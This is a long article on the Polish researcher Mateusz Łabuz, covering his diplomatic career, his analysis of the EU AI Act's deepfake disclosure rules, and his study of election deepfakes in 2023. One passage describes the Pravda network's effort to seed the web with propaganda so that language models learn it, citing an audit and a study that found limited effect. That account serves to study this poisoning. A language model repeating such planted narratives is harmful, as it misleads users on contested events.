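# Mateusz Łabuz: career and research on deepfakes, elections and AI regulation

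## From the Polish foreign ministry to research in Hamburg

Mateusz Łabuz is a Polish researcher who studies how European law treats deepfakes, how people use them in election campaigns, and how they affect the private individuals they depict. He heads the International Cybersecurity project at the University of Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH), and before that he was a career diplomat. In 2023 he published on the European Union's planned rules for deepfakes, which legislators were still negotiating, and in 2024 he published studies of deepfakes in elections. Freie Universität Berlin lists one of his election studies in the reading for a course.

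A deepfake is an image, audio recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI so that it falsely appears authentic. The German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, in a release distributed by the science news service idw, likewise speaks of "deceptively real" audio, video and images. Synthetic media is the wider term, and covers any content that AI generates or substantially alters, whether or not it deceives anyone. A cartoon avatar that reads the weather is synthetic media and nothing worse; a cloned voice in which a minister appears to resign is also a deepfake. (Łabuz himself usually writes "deep fake", in two words, and the spelling survives in his titles.)

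The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It regulates deepfakes mainly through transparency obligations. Förster, Deck and colleagues (2025) summarise these in *A Multi-Level Strategy for Deepfake Content Moderation under EU Regulation* as a duty to mark deepfakes when a system generates them and to label them when someone shares them.

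### Career

Łabuz graduated from Poland's Diplomatic Academy and served in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, according to his IFSH staff profile, *Dr Mateusz Łabuz*. His earliest listed publications are two volumes on international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, which the ministry's Legal and Treaty Department published in 2019. He was one of eight editors on each. The first is a Polish edition of the San Remo Manual, a restatement by experts of the law of armed conflict at sea. The second is Poland's fourth report on how it implements and spreads knowledge of humanitarian law, covering 2015 to 2018. His next listed publications date from 2023, when his work on deepfakes begins.

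The ministry also posted him to the Polish embassy in Berlin, where he was responsible for the security policy section, according to his author biography on Spider's Web, a Polish technology site he writes for. He still writes about Germany, and he publishes in German, Polish and English.

He took his doctorate at Chemnitz University of Technology, in Saxony, with research on deepfakes and synthetic media. AIDAQ's speaker biography, *Mateusz Łabuz*, describes him as simultaneously a diplomat in the foreign ministry, a doctoral researcher in Chemnitz and a lecturer at two universities in Kraków. The event it was written for had invited him to a session on tools and strategies against deepfakes.

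His published biographies do not give the dissertation's title, the year of the degree or the supervisor's name, and they mention no earlier degrees. They also do not give dates for his time at the Diplomatic Academy, his entry into the ministry or his posting to Berlin. The first firm date in the public record after 2019 is November 2024, when he joined IFSH.

In July 2026 IFSH still listed him, now as a senior researcher with a contact address in Berlin rather than Hamburg. Eleven of the seventeen journal articles on the institute's list are dated 2025 or 2026, but journals can take a long time to publish, so he may well have written some of them before the move. His book for general readers, *Przed waszą erą* ("Before Your Era"), came out in Polish and in German translation in 2026.

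Łabuz has also run WarHist.pl for more than twenty years. According to Spider's Web, it is one of the largest Polish websites on the history of the Second World War.

### Teaching, fellowships and co-authors

Łabuz teaches fact-checking and disinformation at two universities in Kraków. He also teaches cybersecurity at one of them, the Pontifical University of John Paul II, and artificial intelligence at the other, the University of the National Education Commission.

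His other affiliations are mostly with policy organisations. He is a non-resident fellow of CEE Digital Democracy Watch in Warsaw, which has published several of his policy papers, and of Future Shift Labs in New Delhi, which published reports he co-wrote on AI in the 2024 election campaigns and on cognitive warfare. The Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *Mateusz Łabuz* page also lists him as a non-resident fellow there and as a member of a Polish justice ministry task force on children's online safety. He sits on the Hybrid Resilience Board of the Cyberintelligence Institute, a German think tank, and belongs to the expert pool of EU CyberNet, the EU's cybersecurity capacity-building network.

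Much of his research is joint work, and his co-authors tend to vary by topic. He and Christopher Nehring, a historian of intelligence services who works on disinformation, wrote the election studies and an article on whether fears of an "information apocalypse" are overblown. He works with Maria Pawelec on sexualising deepfakes, which show real people naked or in sexual acts without their consent, and on the flattering campaign images that they both call softfakes. Pawelec works on media and technology ethics and heads a project at the University of Tübingen on protecting citizens' privacy and other rights against deepfakes, according to the university's *Maria Pawelec* page.

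Two other co-authors share his interest in political advertising. He and the political scientist Grażyna Strnad asked whether deliberative democracy, the ideal of decision by public reasoning, can gain anything from deepfakes in campaigns; they have also written on South Korea. He and Sławomir Soczyński applied the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank is replaced, to the regulation of altered political images. He worked with Mikołaj Małecki, a specialist in Polish criminal law, on how the existing code handles deepfakes that sexualise children. Matthias Schulze, who works on cybersecurity, is his most frequent co-author on subjects other than deepfakes.

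### Security research at IFSH

IFSH, a peace research institute, lists hybrid threats and cognitive warfare among Łabuz's fields. Hybrid threats combine sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation, usually short of open war. Cognitive warfare is hostile activity meant to change how a population thinks and decides. A convincing deepfake can be used in either, so his specialty is relevant to the institute's work.

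A 2026 article by Lena-Sophie Drews and Łabuz, which IFSH lists as *Eine Typologie nationaler Cybersicherheitsarchitekturen*, compares the models of Germany, France and Poland to sort national cybersecurity architectures into types. A cybersecurity architecture is the arrangement of authorities and other bodies that share responsibility for a country's digital defence. The three countries distribute power differently. Germany is a federation, and according to Rehbohm and Sandkuhl's *Referenzarchitektur Cybersicherheit im Föderalsystem Deutschlands* (2023), each of its sixteen federal states has to organise the bodies in its region into a structure that can withstand attack, and these structures also have to fit together. France and Poland are unitary states and do not face the problem in that form. A typology can show which parts of an arrangement depend on a country's constitution, and so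 which parts another country could reasonably copy.

Divided responsibility also contributed to the trouble in Berlin in January 2026. On 3 January attackers struck a poorly secured power line in the southwest of the city, leaving more than 45,000 households without electricity and heating for days. Care homes had to wait for mobile generators, some of which the army then had to fuel, and power was not stable again until 9 January. *Bedingt resilient* (2026), a working paper by Rudischhauser, Fella, Łabuz and Schulze for Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy, drew lessons from the outage within the month.

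They write that Germans often confuse resilience with invulnerability, when it means the ability to keep working through a disruption and recover fast. By that standard, Berlin did badly. The blackout was the third serious incident in the region within two years, after arson attacks that cut power to the Tesla factory in Grünheide in March 2024 and to a business park in Adlershof in September 2025. Each time, it took days to restore supply over substitute lines. They also object to a threshold in the draft federal law on critical infrastructure. Many of its duties would bind only operators that serve more than 500,000 people, while the blackout affected roughly 100,000.

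They then turn to trust, which connects the subject to Łabuz's other interests. They argue that sabotage both destroys equipment and strengthens the impression that the state can no longer perform its basic functions. The second effect does not depend on who did it. A letter from a supposed left-wing extremist group claimed responsibility for the Berlin attack, while others speculated that its wording looked like a translation from Russian. That suspicion had not been confirmed when the authors wrote. They argue that the uncertainty itself helps an attacker, since politicians under pressure to name a culprit may add to the public's confusion. They connect this with "reflexive control", a Russian doctrine of steering opponents into actions that serve Moscow. They also cite a *Berliner Zeitung* headline that contrasted the darkness in Berlin with the 1,700 German generators supplying power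 in Ukraine, a comparison that would have suited a hostile campaign.

When electricity and mobile networks fail, official messages sent to phones reach nobody, and rumours spread. The authors therefore want FM radio, sirens, loudspeaker vans and local information points kept ready as low-tech alternatives. They also want regular exercises that involve the public, as in Finland and Japan. They point out that only a few years earlier, Germany had dropped a requirement for mobile operators to keep masts running on emergency power for at least eight hours.

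The practical argument is strong, and it holds whether the attackers were Russian agents, German extremists or neither. The claim about trust has less support. The paper describes a plausible way for a technical failure to become a political one, but it does not measure what Berliners thought of their government before and after the attack. Official advice has since moved in a similar direction on the practical side. In June 2026 Berlin's Expertenkommission (2026) asked everyone with a role in a crisis to be able to keep core functions running independently for ten days by 2029, and called for emergency communication that tells recipients what to do.

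Memetic warfare is the use of memes, the jokes and images that people copy and share online, as weapons in a conflict. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use them, and Munk (2026), in *Memetic warfare explained*, also finds them in American messaging about Greenland. They are effective because they are funny and spread quickly. In a 2025 commentary in *Tagesspiegel Background*, Łabuz asked German readers whether "we" are ready for this battlefield. In a 2026 article on Poland, he and Katarzyna Mika-Łabuz treat memetic warfare as a threat to cognitive security, meaning the protection of people's thinking and judgement from hostile manipulation. They look at legal approaches and at safeguards outside the law.

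There are good reasons to combine legal restrictions with education and quick official replies. A fact-checker can refute a forged document, but a meme may make no false claim, or no claim at all. Many memes are satire, which democracies protect, and the people who forward them are usually ordinary citizens who found them funny. A ban broad enough to cover a foreign campaign would also cover a good deal of domestic politics. But education and official replies do little about the organised accounts that start such a campaign, so the law still has some role. Deepfakes raise the same difficulty, because a parody and a deception may be made with the same software.

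In a 2026 article for Spider's Web, whose title translates as "My chatbot Vladimir", Łabuz and the journalist Rafał Pikuła describe a Russian attempt to influence people through chatbots, rather than directly as memes do. Their premise is that establishing the truth and writing it down takes more work and money than making something up, and that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made fabrication even cheaper. Russia can therefore fill the web with its own account of events, from which the models then learn. They consider the method simple and, unfortunately, effective.

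The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda online. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) concludes that the purpose is almost certainly to shape the answers of language models. Its audit found the network's material in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for training, along with signs that models had absorbed it.

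For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, researchers tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. UTS (2025) reports that only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The researchers attributed these references to "data voids", topics on which little credible information exists, and found little evidence of successful manipulation.

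The study used only thirteen prompts and predates the current models, so it cannot settle the question, but it is evidence against calling the propaganda "effective" in general. Yet the data-void explanation is surprisingly close to Łabuz and Pikuła's economic premise that chatbots find cheap propaganda where nobody has paid for accurate reporting. If that is how the propaganda gets through, reliable reporting on neglected topics, in the languages people use to ask about them, may do more good than blocking more Russian websites.

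## How he judges the AI Act's rules on deepfakes

Łabuz has written about the AI Act's provisions on deepfakes since they were drafts, and his view has changed little. He thinks the rules are worth having but will address only a small part of the problem. IFSH lists a 2025 article he wrote in Polish, whose title translates as "Weaknesses, oversights, but also a step forward".

In *Regulating Deep Fakes in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), Łabuz worked from two drafts, the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 and the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023. He warned that the final text might make his article obsolete, and it partly did, because the legislators removed several of the faults he had found.

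### From Article 52(3) to Article 50

The Commission's draft described deepfakes only in passing, in Article 52(3), which required the "user" of an AI system to disclose that such content was artificial. Parliament added a separate definition to Article 3 and expanded the duty. In the law that the EU adopted in 2024, Article 3(60) defines deepfakes and Article 50 divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it professionally.

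| | Commission draft (2021) | Parliament's amendments (2023) | Final AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the definition | Inside Article 52(3) | Article 3(1), point 44d | Article 3(60) |
| What a deepfake depicts | Existing persons, objects, places, entities or events | Persons who seem to say or do things they did not | Existing persons, objects, places, entities or events |
| Text | Outside the rule | In the disclosure duty, but not in the definition | A separate duty in Article 50(4) |
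| Who discloses to the audience | The user | The user, who also names the maker where possible | The deployer, under Article 50(4) |
| Machine-readable marks | No duty in Article 52(3) | No duty in Article 52(3) | The provider adds them, under Article 50(2) |

Łabuz drew four elements from Parliament's definition, and content had to meet all of them to count as a deepfake. The technical element is that AI produced or altered the content. The typological element is the medium, which must be audio, image or video. The element he calls subjective is the subject of the depiction, which is a person in Parliament's text. The effectual element is the effect on the audience, to whom the content must falsely appear authentic and seem to show someone saying or doing something they never said or did.

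In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and share prices in New York briefly fell. The image met the technical and typological elements of the definition, and it evidently looked authentic to enough people. But it showed no person saying or doing anything, so under Parliament's wording it would not have been a deepfake or needed a label. Łabuz called this narrowing of the definition a mistake. He said other images without people could also start unrest, such as those of invented natural disasters, war damage or desecrated religious symbols, and falsified satellite images. The final law restored objects, places and events to the definition, so it covers the Pentagon image.

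Łabuz also complained that Parliament had left the status of "textual deepfakes" unclear, and he suggested a separate provision for AI-written text. Article 50(4) of the final Act resolved this by adding one for text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The disclosure duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The EU did not adopt two of his other views. He welcomed Parliament's decision to delete the words "to a person" from the phrase about false appearance because he thought this widened the range of possible targets, but the final text restored them. The European Commission nevertheless reads the words broadly in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Deployers must consider everyone likely to see the content, and content that would fool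 only the children or older people among them may still count as a deepfake. Łabuz also held that a deepfake by its nature implies an intent to deceive. The Commission requires no such intent, and it has the better argument. A film studio that uses a deepfake of a dead actor may only want to entertain, and Łabuz himself insists that the technology has many good uses.

The EU has only partly met his demand for consistent wording. In *Deep Fakes and the AI Act*, a University of Sydney blog post summarising his 2024 article, he noted that three EU laws describe deepfakes in slightly different terms, and that the AI Act itself contains two different descriptions. For example, Recital 134, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, uses the phrase "appreciable" resemblance, while Article 3(60) requires only resemblance.

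### The risk category

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems and leaves most of the rest largely unregulated. Deepfakes belong to the low-risk group but must be disclosed, so commentators speak of a quasi-category of "limited" or "specific" risk.

Matúš Mesarčík and colleagues, whom Łabuz cites, criticized the Commission for not explaining why its draft kept deepfakes out of the high-risk class when some of them directly violate fundamental rights. The German Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, also suggested classing deepfakes as high-risk. The draft did put police software for detecting deepfakes in that class, and so regulated it more strictly than deepfakes themselves. Parliament removed this provision, which Łabuz thought was common sense.

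He proposes leaving deepfakes in the low-risk class with disclosure duties, except for narrowly defined groups that would face stricter rules. Candidates might receive extra protection before an election, and he would ban pornographic deepfakes altogether. He reasons that the harm depends on the context and that no institution could assess the danger of every deepfake people produce.

The case for bans is stronger than the case for moving some deepfakes to the high-risk class. Systems mostly fall into that class because of their intended use, but a damaging deepfake can come from a general tool whose developer never intended that use. Stricter duties for systems that make deepfakes of candidates would therefore apply to few systems. A ban on the act itself applies whatever tool someone uses. Łabuz concedes that even a higher risk category would not stop malicious makers.

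The legislators kept the limited-risk approach in the final Act. In *Deep fakes and the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Łabuz (2024) argued that this approach should only be a first step towards stricter protection of individuals. In his summary for the Sydney blog, he called the failure to address non-consensual pornography the biggest shortcoming of the rules and complained that the legislators had not even mentioned its victims in the recitals. A separate directive obliges member states to make such pornography a crime, and the EU has since planned a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems designed to generate it.

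### How much disclosure can reach

Łabuz mainly doubts that a duty to disclose deepfakes is an effective remedy. A state that fakes an enemy president's surrender, as Russia did with Volodymyr Zelensky in 2022, will not label the fake. Neither will people who make pornographic deepfakes, which made up more than 90% of all deepfakes online by some estimates he cites. He expected the duty to reduce the number of deepfakes that ordinary users make with simple software, but not to affect specialised actors.

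Even when a deepfake is labelled, the label protects the viewer more than the person depicted. A woman whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake suffers the humiliation whether or not the video is labelled as artificial. Labels may also help viewers less than intended, since research that Łabuz cites found that people who have seen a false story before tend to rate it as more accurate.

This forecast is based on motives and known cases rather than measurement. The 90% estimate covers content in circulation and doesn't measure what people see or believe. But the reasoning about malicious actors is hard to dispute as it applies to users, the only people Article 52(3) required to disclose a deepfake.

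In 2023 Łabuz doubted whether the burden should rest on users and suggested additional duties for providers. The final law goes further by requiring providers, under Article 50(2), to add a machine-readable mark to their systems' output, whatever the user intends. A fraudster who uses a compliant image generator therefore gets a marked picture and has to remove the mark or find another tool. Łabuz's forecast about the old duty does not fully apply to this new one.

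The marks' effectiveness depends on whether they can be removed. Förster and colleagues, most of them at the University of Bayreuth, reviewed 54 papers to find out which marking methods could meet the EU's requirements, and concluded that no single method is enough. Metadata, which is stored alongside the content, leaves the picture intact but is easy to remove. Watermarks in the signal or in the pixel values are more robust, but no watermarking method withstands every kind of attack.

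The AI Act also leaves a gap for private users, because its definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes a deepfake of a neighbour for fun therefore has no duty under the Act to label it. Łabuz expects online platforms to close this gap by making their users label AI content. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lists prominent markings for fakes made with any tool among the measures that very large platforms may take against systemic risks.

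But a platform must first know which uploads are fake, and Förster and colleagues point out that it cannot trace the origin of its users' content with enough certainty. They propose checking in two stages. The platform first looks for marks, including those that certify a genuine recording. It then examines unmarked content using both detection software and human fact-checkers, and weights the result by the risk in that context. The strategy is based on a review of the literature rather than a trial on a platform. Łabuz's solution thus leaves a lot of work to companies that have no labelling duty under the AI Act because they only host content.

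### What a label should look like

In 2023, Łabuz proposed specific rules for labels. A video should carry a written notice throughout, so that viewers stay aware that AI is involved. On an image, the text should be part of the picture itself. An audio recording should include a spoken notice at least at the beginning and the end, depending on its length. He took an interest in a Washington State law that requires election audio longer than two minutes to also repeat the notice at least every two minutes.

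He also wants simple language. In a survey by the German digital association Bitkom, only 15% of respondents could explain what a deepfake was, while 84% wanted deepfakes marked. In a Dutch experiment he cites, videos carried red, yellow or green labels for false, unconfirmed or confirmed content. Even these basic labels made viewers significantly more sceptical, which is encouraging, though scepticism helps only if viewers apply it to misleading videos.

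The Commission's guidelines partly match these proposals. They require a label that people can see or hear without special tools, no later than when they first encounter the content. Where people may miss the beginning, the deployer should repeat the label later if possible. The guidelines do not require a caption throughout.

Łabuz would label a whole recording even if only part of it is fake, to avoid further manipulation. This is simple to enforce, but if someone alters ten seconds of an hour-long debate, a general warning casts doubt on the rest without identifying the fake part. A general label that also gives the time of the alteration would serve viewers better. VAUNET's *Transparency of media content generated by AI* similarly warns, on behalf of Germany's private media, that too much labelling could make audiences doubt trustworthy editorial work.

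### Satire

The Act has looser disclosure rules for deepfakes in evidently satirical, artistic, creative or fictional works. The deployer still has to disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. Łabuz would remove this exception and have satire labelled like any other deepfake.

He argues that satire is only "evident" to some people. Viewers differ in their political knowledge and their experience with media, and a clip that was plainly a joke on a comedy programme may lose its context when somebody reposts it. Propagandists can also use humour as cover and, if challenged, say they were joking. If the joke is as obvious as its maker believes, Łabuz sees no harm in a label. In *Labelling deepfakes under EU law*, Gabor argues more broadly that labelling all artificial content would prevent many of the problems it causes, or at least make it easier to detect.

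The claim that a label does no harm is weak. Some parody depends on the audience briefly believing it, which a caption from the first frame prevents. The duty to label also applies to people who mock politicians, and breaking it can lead to fines, so a cautious satirist might drop a piece altogether. The Commission justifies the lighter rule by freedom of expression and freedom of the arts. The law firm Wiggin, in *EU AI Act and Deep Fakes*, also calls for rules that separate harmful manipulation from creative storytelling. Łabuz warns that undemocratic governments may use the fight against deepfakes to justify censorship, but he does not think that a duty to label violates free speech.

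In practice his position is close to the Commission's. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. The ordinary label applies if the audience might not recognise the satire, and a deepfake that both informs and entertains counts as informative. In 2023 the Center for Political Beauty, a German group of activist artists, published a deepfake in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a ban on the far-right party AfD. Many viewers could have taken it for a real address, so under the guidelines it would probably need the ordinary label today, whereas a film that digitally makes an actor look younger would not.

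Łabuz's point about lost context still holds. A notice in the opening credits is lost when someone posts a thirty-second clip. A small permanent mark in the corner of the picture would stay with the clip and spoil few jokes, and the lighter rule already allows it.

### The word "existing"

The final definition says a deepfake must resemble "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events, restoring a word that Parliament had dropped. Łabuz (2025), in *A Teleological Interpretation of the Definition of DeepFakes*, examined what happens if a court takes this word literally. A generated video of an invented nurse describing invented deaths at an invented hospital resembles no particular thing that exists, so on a narrow reading it is not a deepfake and needs no visible label. The results could be arbitrary, since a fake explosion beside the real Pentagon would count as a deepfake, but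 the same explosion beside an anonymous office block captioned as the Pentagon might not.

He answers by interpreting the provision teleologically, or in light of its purpose, and supports this reading with the provision's place in the Act as a whole. The transparency rules are meant to protect people from deception, and an invented nurse can deceive them as effectively as an imitation of a real minister. "Existing" should therefore not require an identifiable original.

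There is a serious objection to this. The legislators chose the word, and it would add little meaning if everything realistic counted. The rule's purpose alone cannot settle the question either, because almost any extension of a protective rule would serve its purpose, and a company that risks a fine should be able to tell from the text what the rule covers.

But the literal reading is narrower than the wording requires. Article 3(60) requires content to resemble existing persons, not to depict an identifiable one, and a realistic invented nurse does resemble existing people. On this view, the word "existing" still excludes imaginary creatures such as dragons. The wording therefore leaves room for Łabuz's interpretation, and the law's purpose is a good reason to choose it. The answer also matters less than it might seem, because providers must add machine-readable marks to synthetic content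 whether or not it is a deepfake.

The Commission has come to the same conclusion. Under its guidelines, the person, object or event must exist, or could plausibly exist or have existed, and realistic AI-generated personas count as persons. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and mice arguing about cheese do not qualify. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the argument could still matter there.

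A broad definition makes it harder to distinguish deepfakes from ordinary photography. Meding and Sorge, in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024), point to Samsung phones that use AI to improve pictures of the moon, and to Google's "Best Take", which combines faces from several shots of a group. Both can produce a convincing image of something the camera never recorded in that form. Meding and Sorge conclude that the Act's unclear provisions make compliance difficult, and that its exceptions may be too broad or too limited.

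The guidelines now exempt minor edits such as colour correction, noise reduction or the removal of a passer-by, as long as they do not affect how people judge the picture's authenticity. This helps with phone-enhanced photos of the moon, but whether Best Take edits are exempt still depends on the context. A family portrait edited so that everyone smiles at once doesn't need a warning, but a news photograph edited to show two hostile presidents smiling at each other may need one.

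### The rules in late 2026

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, gave providers whose generative systems were on the market before that day until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. Deployers received no extra time to label deepfakes, but they don't have to label those they made before August. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. In 2023, Łabuz thought it was fair to criticise the draft for lacking sanctions.

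He had also said that disclosure would only work with common standards. A code of practice on marking and labelling followed on 10 June 2026. Signing it is voluntary, and independent experts drew it up, according to PPC Land (2026). Faegre Drinker (2026) explain that providers who sign generally have to mark their output in several layers, while deployers label deepfakes and certain texts. The layered marking fits the Bayreuth finding that no single method is enough. Reed Smith report that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate for demonstrating compliance. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they meet the same duties.

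The European Commission (2026) approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July but said that they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By early November, its page for the guidelines listed them as adopted and available in 23 languages.

Łabuz's 2026 chapter in the *Handbook of AI-based Media Disruption*, "Toward Transparency of Synthetic Media", is about synthetic media more broadly, to which the marking duty also applies.

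He has also written about hostility to EU regulation in general. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad, because companies that want to sell in Europe adopt them and other governments copy them. In 2023 Łabuz hoped the AI Act would become a global benchmark in this way. In a 2025 essay for The Loop, a political science blog, he described a "reverse Brussels effect", in which critics use their objections to EU regulations to attack liberal values.

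Łabuz has published many objections to the AI Act himself, but he wants it made clearer and stricter, not repealed. Still, a critic's motives don't determine whether the criticism is right. Satirists who object to compulsory labels are defending free expression, which is also a liberal value, and their argument deserves an answer even if opponents of all regulation repeat it.

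## What he found about deepfakes in elections and campaigning

Łabuz's main work on elections is *On the Way to Deep Fake Democracy?* (2024), a study with Christopher Nehring. Since 2018, writers had been predicting an "information apocalypse" in which deepfakes would destroy public trust in recordings and in information generally. With about half the world's population due to vote in 2024, Łabuz and Nehring examined the role of deepfakes in the 2023 campaigns. They found election deepfakes in eleven countries, but thought the fakes had influenced the election in only two, Turkey and Slovakia. They did not consider the influence decisive in either country.

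### Eleven countries

They identified 85 major elections in 2023 and 2024 from international election calendars. In December 2023 they searched Google for "deepfake" and "deep fake", each combined with "election" or with a country's name. They went through the reports by hand and followed up the matches, in local media where they could. They found the French and British cases separately. They excluded political deepfakes with no direct link to an election, such as those in Germany, Israel and Sudan.

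The method depends on media reports, mostly in English, so it misses local cases and anything that circulated only in closed groups. The authors admit this but argue that the talk of an apocalypse also comes from journalism. That makes press coverage a reasonable place to test such talk, though a poor guide to how common election deepfakes were. The result also shouldn't be read as eleven elections out of 85, because many of the 85 were still months away when the authors searched, and deepfakes become more likely as polling day approaches.

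Outside Turkey, Slovakia and Argentina, their cases included these:

| Country | What the deepfake showed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Hillary Clinton suggesting that Democrats could control Ron DeSantis | Almost 900,000 views; X labelled it as AI-generated |
| United Kingdom | Labour leader Keir Starmer swearing at his staff | Nearly 1.5 million hits; Labour quickly exposed it |
| Poland | Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki's cloned voice reading leaked emails, in clips by the main opposition party | Tens of thousands of interactions; critical press |
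| India | Prime Minister Narendra Modi singing popular songs | Several million views for each song |
| Indonesia | President Joko Widodo speaking Chinese | More than 2 million views on TikTok |
| Bulgaria | Prime Minister Nikolai Denkov explaining an investment scheme | The major media quickly exposed it |
| Taiwan | Presidential candidate Ko Wen-je criticising a rival's trip to the USA | Investigators confirmed that it was fake |
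| France | Senate candidate Juliette de Causans on a poster beautified by AI | Criticism of the heavily altered picture |

Some of the largest audiences went to songs and jokes that few people can have taken for real.

### Turkey, Slovakia and Argentina

In May 2023 Muharrem İnce, the third main candidate for the Turkish presidency, withdrew at the end of the campaign after pornographic material depicting him spread on social media. Łabuz and Nehring put his support at about 5%. They count this as influence because his withdrawal could have redistributed those votes, and they consider forcing a candidate out far more serious than mocking one. Germany's federal agency for civic education, the bpb, also notes that İnce had no real chance of winning but explicitly gave the deepfake as his reason for leaving.

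This kind of attack can work without deceiving voters, as long as the victim expects a denial to be useless. It might even work with a genuine recording. The *Guardian* report that the authors cite had "alleged sex tape" in its headline, and they do not explain how anyone established that the material was AI-generated.

The Turkish campaign also showed that deception needs little AI. President Erdoğan's team used a clip that seemed to show his main opponent, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, with a representative of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which Turkey treats as a terrorist organisation. Journalists called it a deepfake, but Łabuz and Nehring think someone probably just merged two separate clips.

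In Slovakia, an audio deepfake appeared two days before the September election, during a legal moratorium on campaigning and reporting. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying Roma votes. Smer, the rival party, won by about five points, as most polls had predicted. The polls moved by around one point in its favour. The authors say this could be statistical error, but could also matter when parties form a coalition. Polls taken before the recording came out can't show its effect.

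The Turkish and Slovak attacks both came at what the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call a "decisional checkpoint", a period before an irrevocable decision that is too short for anyone to correct a lie. In January 2024, just before the vote in Bangladesh, a deepfake showed a candidate announcing her withdrawal. The concern about this tactic seems well founded, whatever its effect in Slovakia.

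Argentina came closest to using deepfakes on a mass scale. In the presidential election of October 2023, Sergio Massa's team generated campaign posters, some in the style of Soviet propaganda, and dozens of images that placed him in film posters and memes as a strong, fearless leader. The team portrayed his opponent, Javier Milei, as a zombie and a madman. It also made a video in which Milei seemed to explain how a market in human organs might work, and labelled it AI-generated. Milei replied with pictures of Massa as a communist leader. His images supposedly reached up to 30 million viewers, and supporters on both sides began making their own.

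Most of the images did not imitate reality, so they were synthetic media but hardly deepfakes under the AI Act. Massa lost, and Łabuz and Nehring do not think any single fake could have changed that. They are more troubled that each side answered the other in kind, as in an arms race, and that some supporters began to dismiss real recordings as fakes.

### Apocalypse or pollution

A popular book and a philosophy article, both from 2020, make the stronger case for fearing deepfakes. Nina Schick, a policy consultant, popularised the word "infocalypse" in *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse*. According to Pawelec (2022) in *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)*, Schick used real cases, including deepfake pornography that silenced an Indian journalist, and predicted that people would stop trusting recordings of human rights violations. The guilty could then more easily dismiss true evidence as fake,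 an advantage that Chesney and Citron call the "liar's dividend".

The article, by the philosopher Regina Rini, is about testimony. Recordings act as an "epistemic backstop" because they can settle disputes about what somebody said, and because people speak more honestly when they know a recording might contradict them. If anyone can fake a recording convincingly, recordings lose both functions, and this could happen even if no deepfake ever changed a vote.

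Łabuz and Nehring accept much of the diagnosis that deepfakes make people doubt genuine images and videos. In October 2023, for example, internet users accused the Israeli government of faking a picture of children killed in the Hamas attack and cited detection software as proof, but the picture was genuine. In Gabon, a false rumour that President Ali Bongo was dead and that a video of him was a deepfake helped to set off an attempted coup in 2019.

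They object to the word "apocalypse" because nobody can say where one would begin, which makes the prediction hard to test, and because they found only scattered cases in 2023. They also think the warnings can be self-fulfilling, since people who keep hearing that no recording is trustworthy may stop trusting real ones. They argue that, at present, it is irresponsible simply not to believe what a video shows. They prefer the term "pollution" of the information environment, a metaphor that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak had also used.

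Pollution is the better word because it comes in degrees, builds up from many small sources, and can be partly cleaned up. CBS rejected about 900 videos that supposedly showed events in Gaza in autumn 2023, which took staff time and money but kept the videos off the air. Still, the authors offer no unit for measuring pollution, so their account is not much easier to test than the one they reject.

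The claim about self-fulfilling alarm is also weaker than they make it sound. They write that research has "already proved" that repeated warnings reduce trust, citing an experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick with a synthetic political video and an analysis by Twomey and colleagues of tweets about deepfakes in the war in Ukraine. Both studies are relevant to uncertainty and distrust, but neither tested the effect of repeated warnings. The idea is plausible and is a good reason for journalists to choose their words carefully, but the effect has not been established.

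The lack of an election swung by deepfakes does not refute Schick or Rini either, because their main concern is what recordings can still prove. Łabuz and Nehring recognise this when they say that uncertainty is harder to measure than election results. They also do not rule out an apocalypse as the final stage of "over-pollution".

### The problem of measurement

The study's main weakness, which its authors admit, is that no accepted method exists for measuring a deepfake's effect on an election result. Because deepfakes circulate alongside other disinformation, their effect may be impossible to isolate. The authors therefore looked only for a direct and decisive effect, and could have missed many smaller ones. To measure the Slovak recording's effect, a researcher would need to know who heard it, how those people would otherwise have voted, and how many stayed at home because of it.

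In their May 2024 policy paper *The Influence of Deep Fakes on Elections*, Gehringer, Nehring and Łabuz wrote that deepfakes had a "measurable effect" in Slovakia and Turkey, but also that researchers still lacked a framework for measuring such effects. "Possible" would have been a better word than "measurable". İnce's withdrawal in Turkey was at least a visible event, but nobody measured the effect in Slovakia, and the bpb considers it almost impossible to determine whether the recording contributed decisively to Šimečka's defeat.

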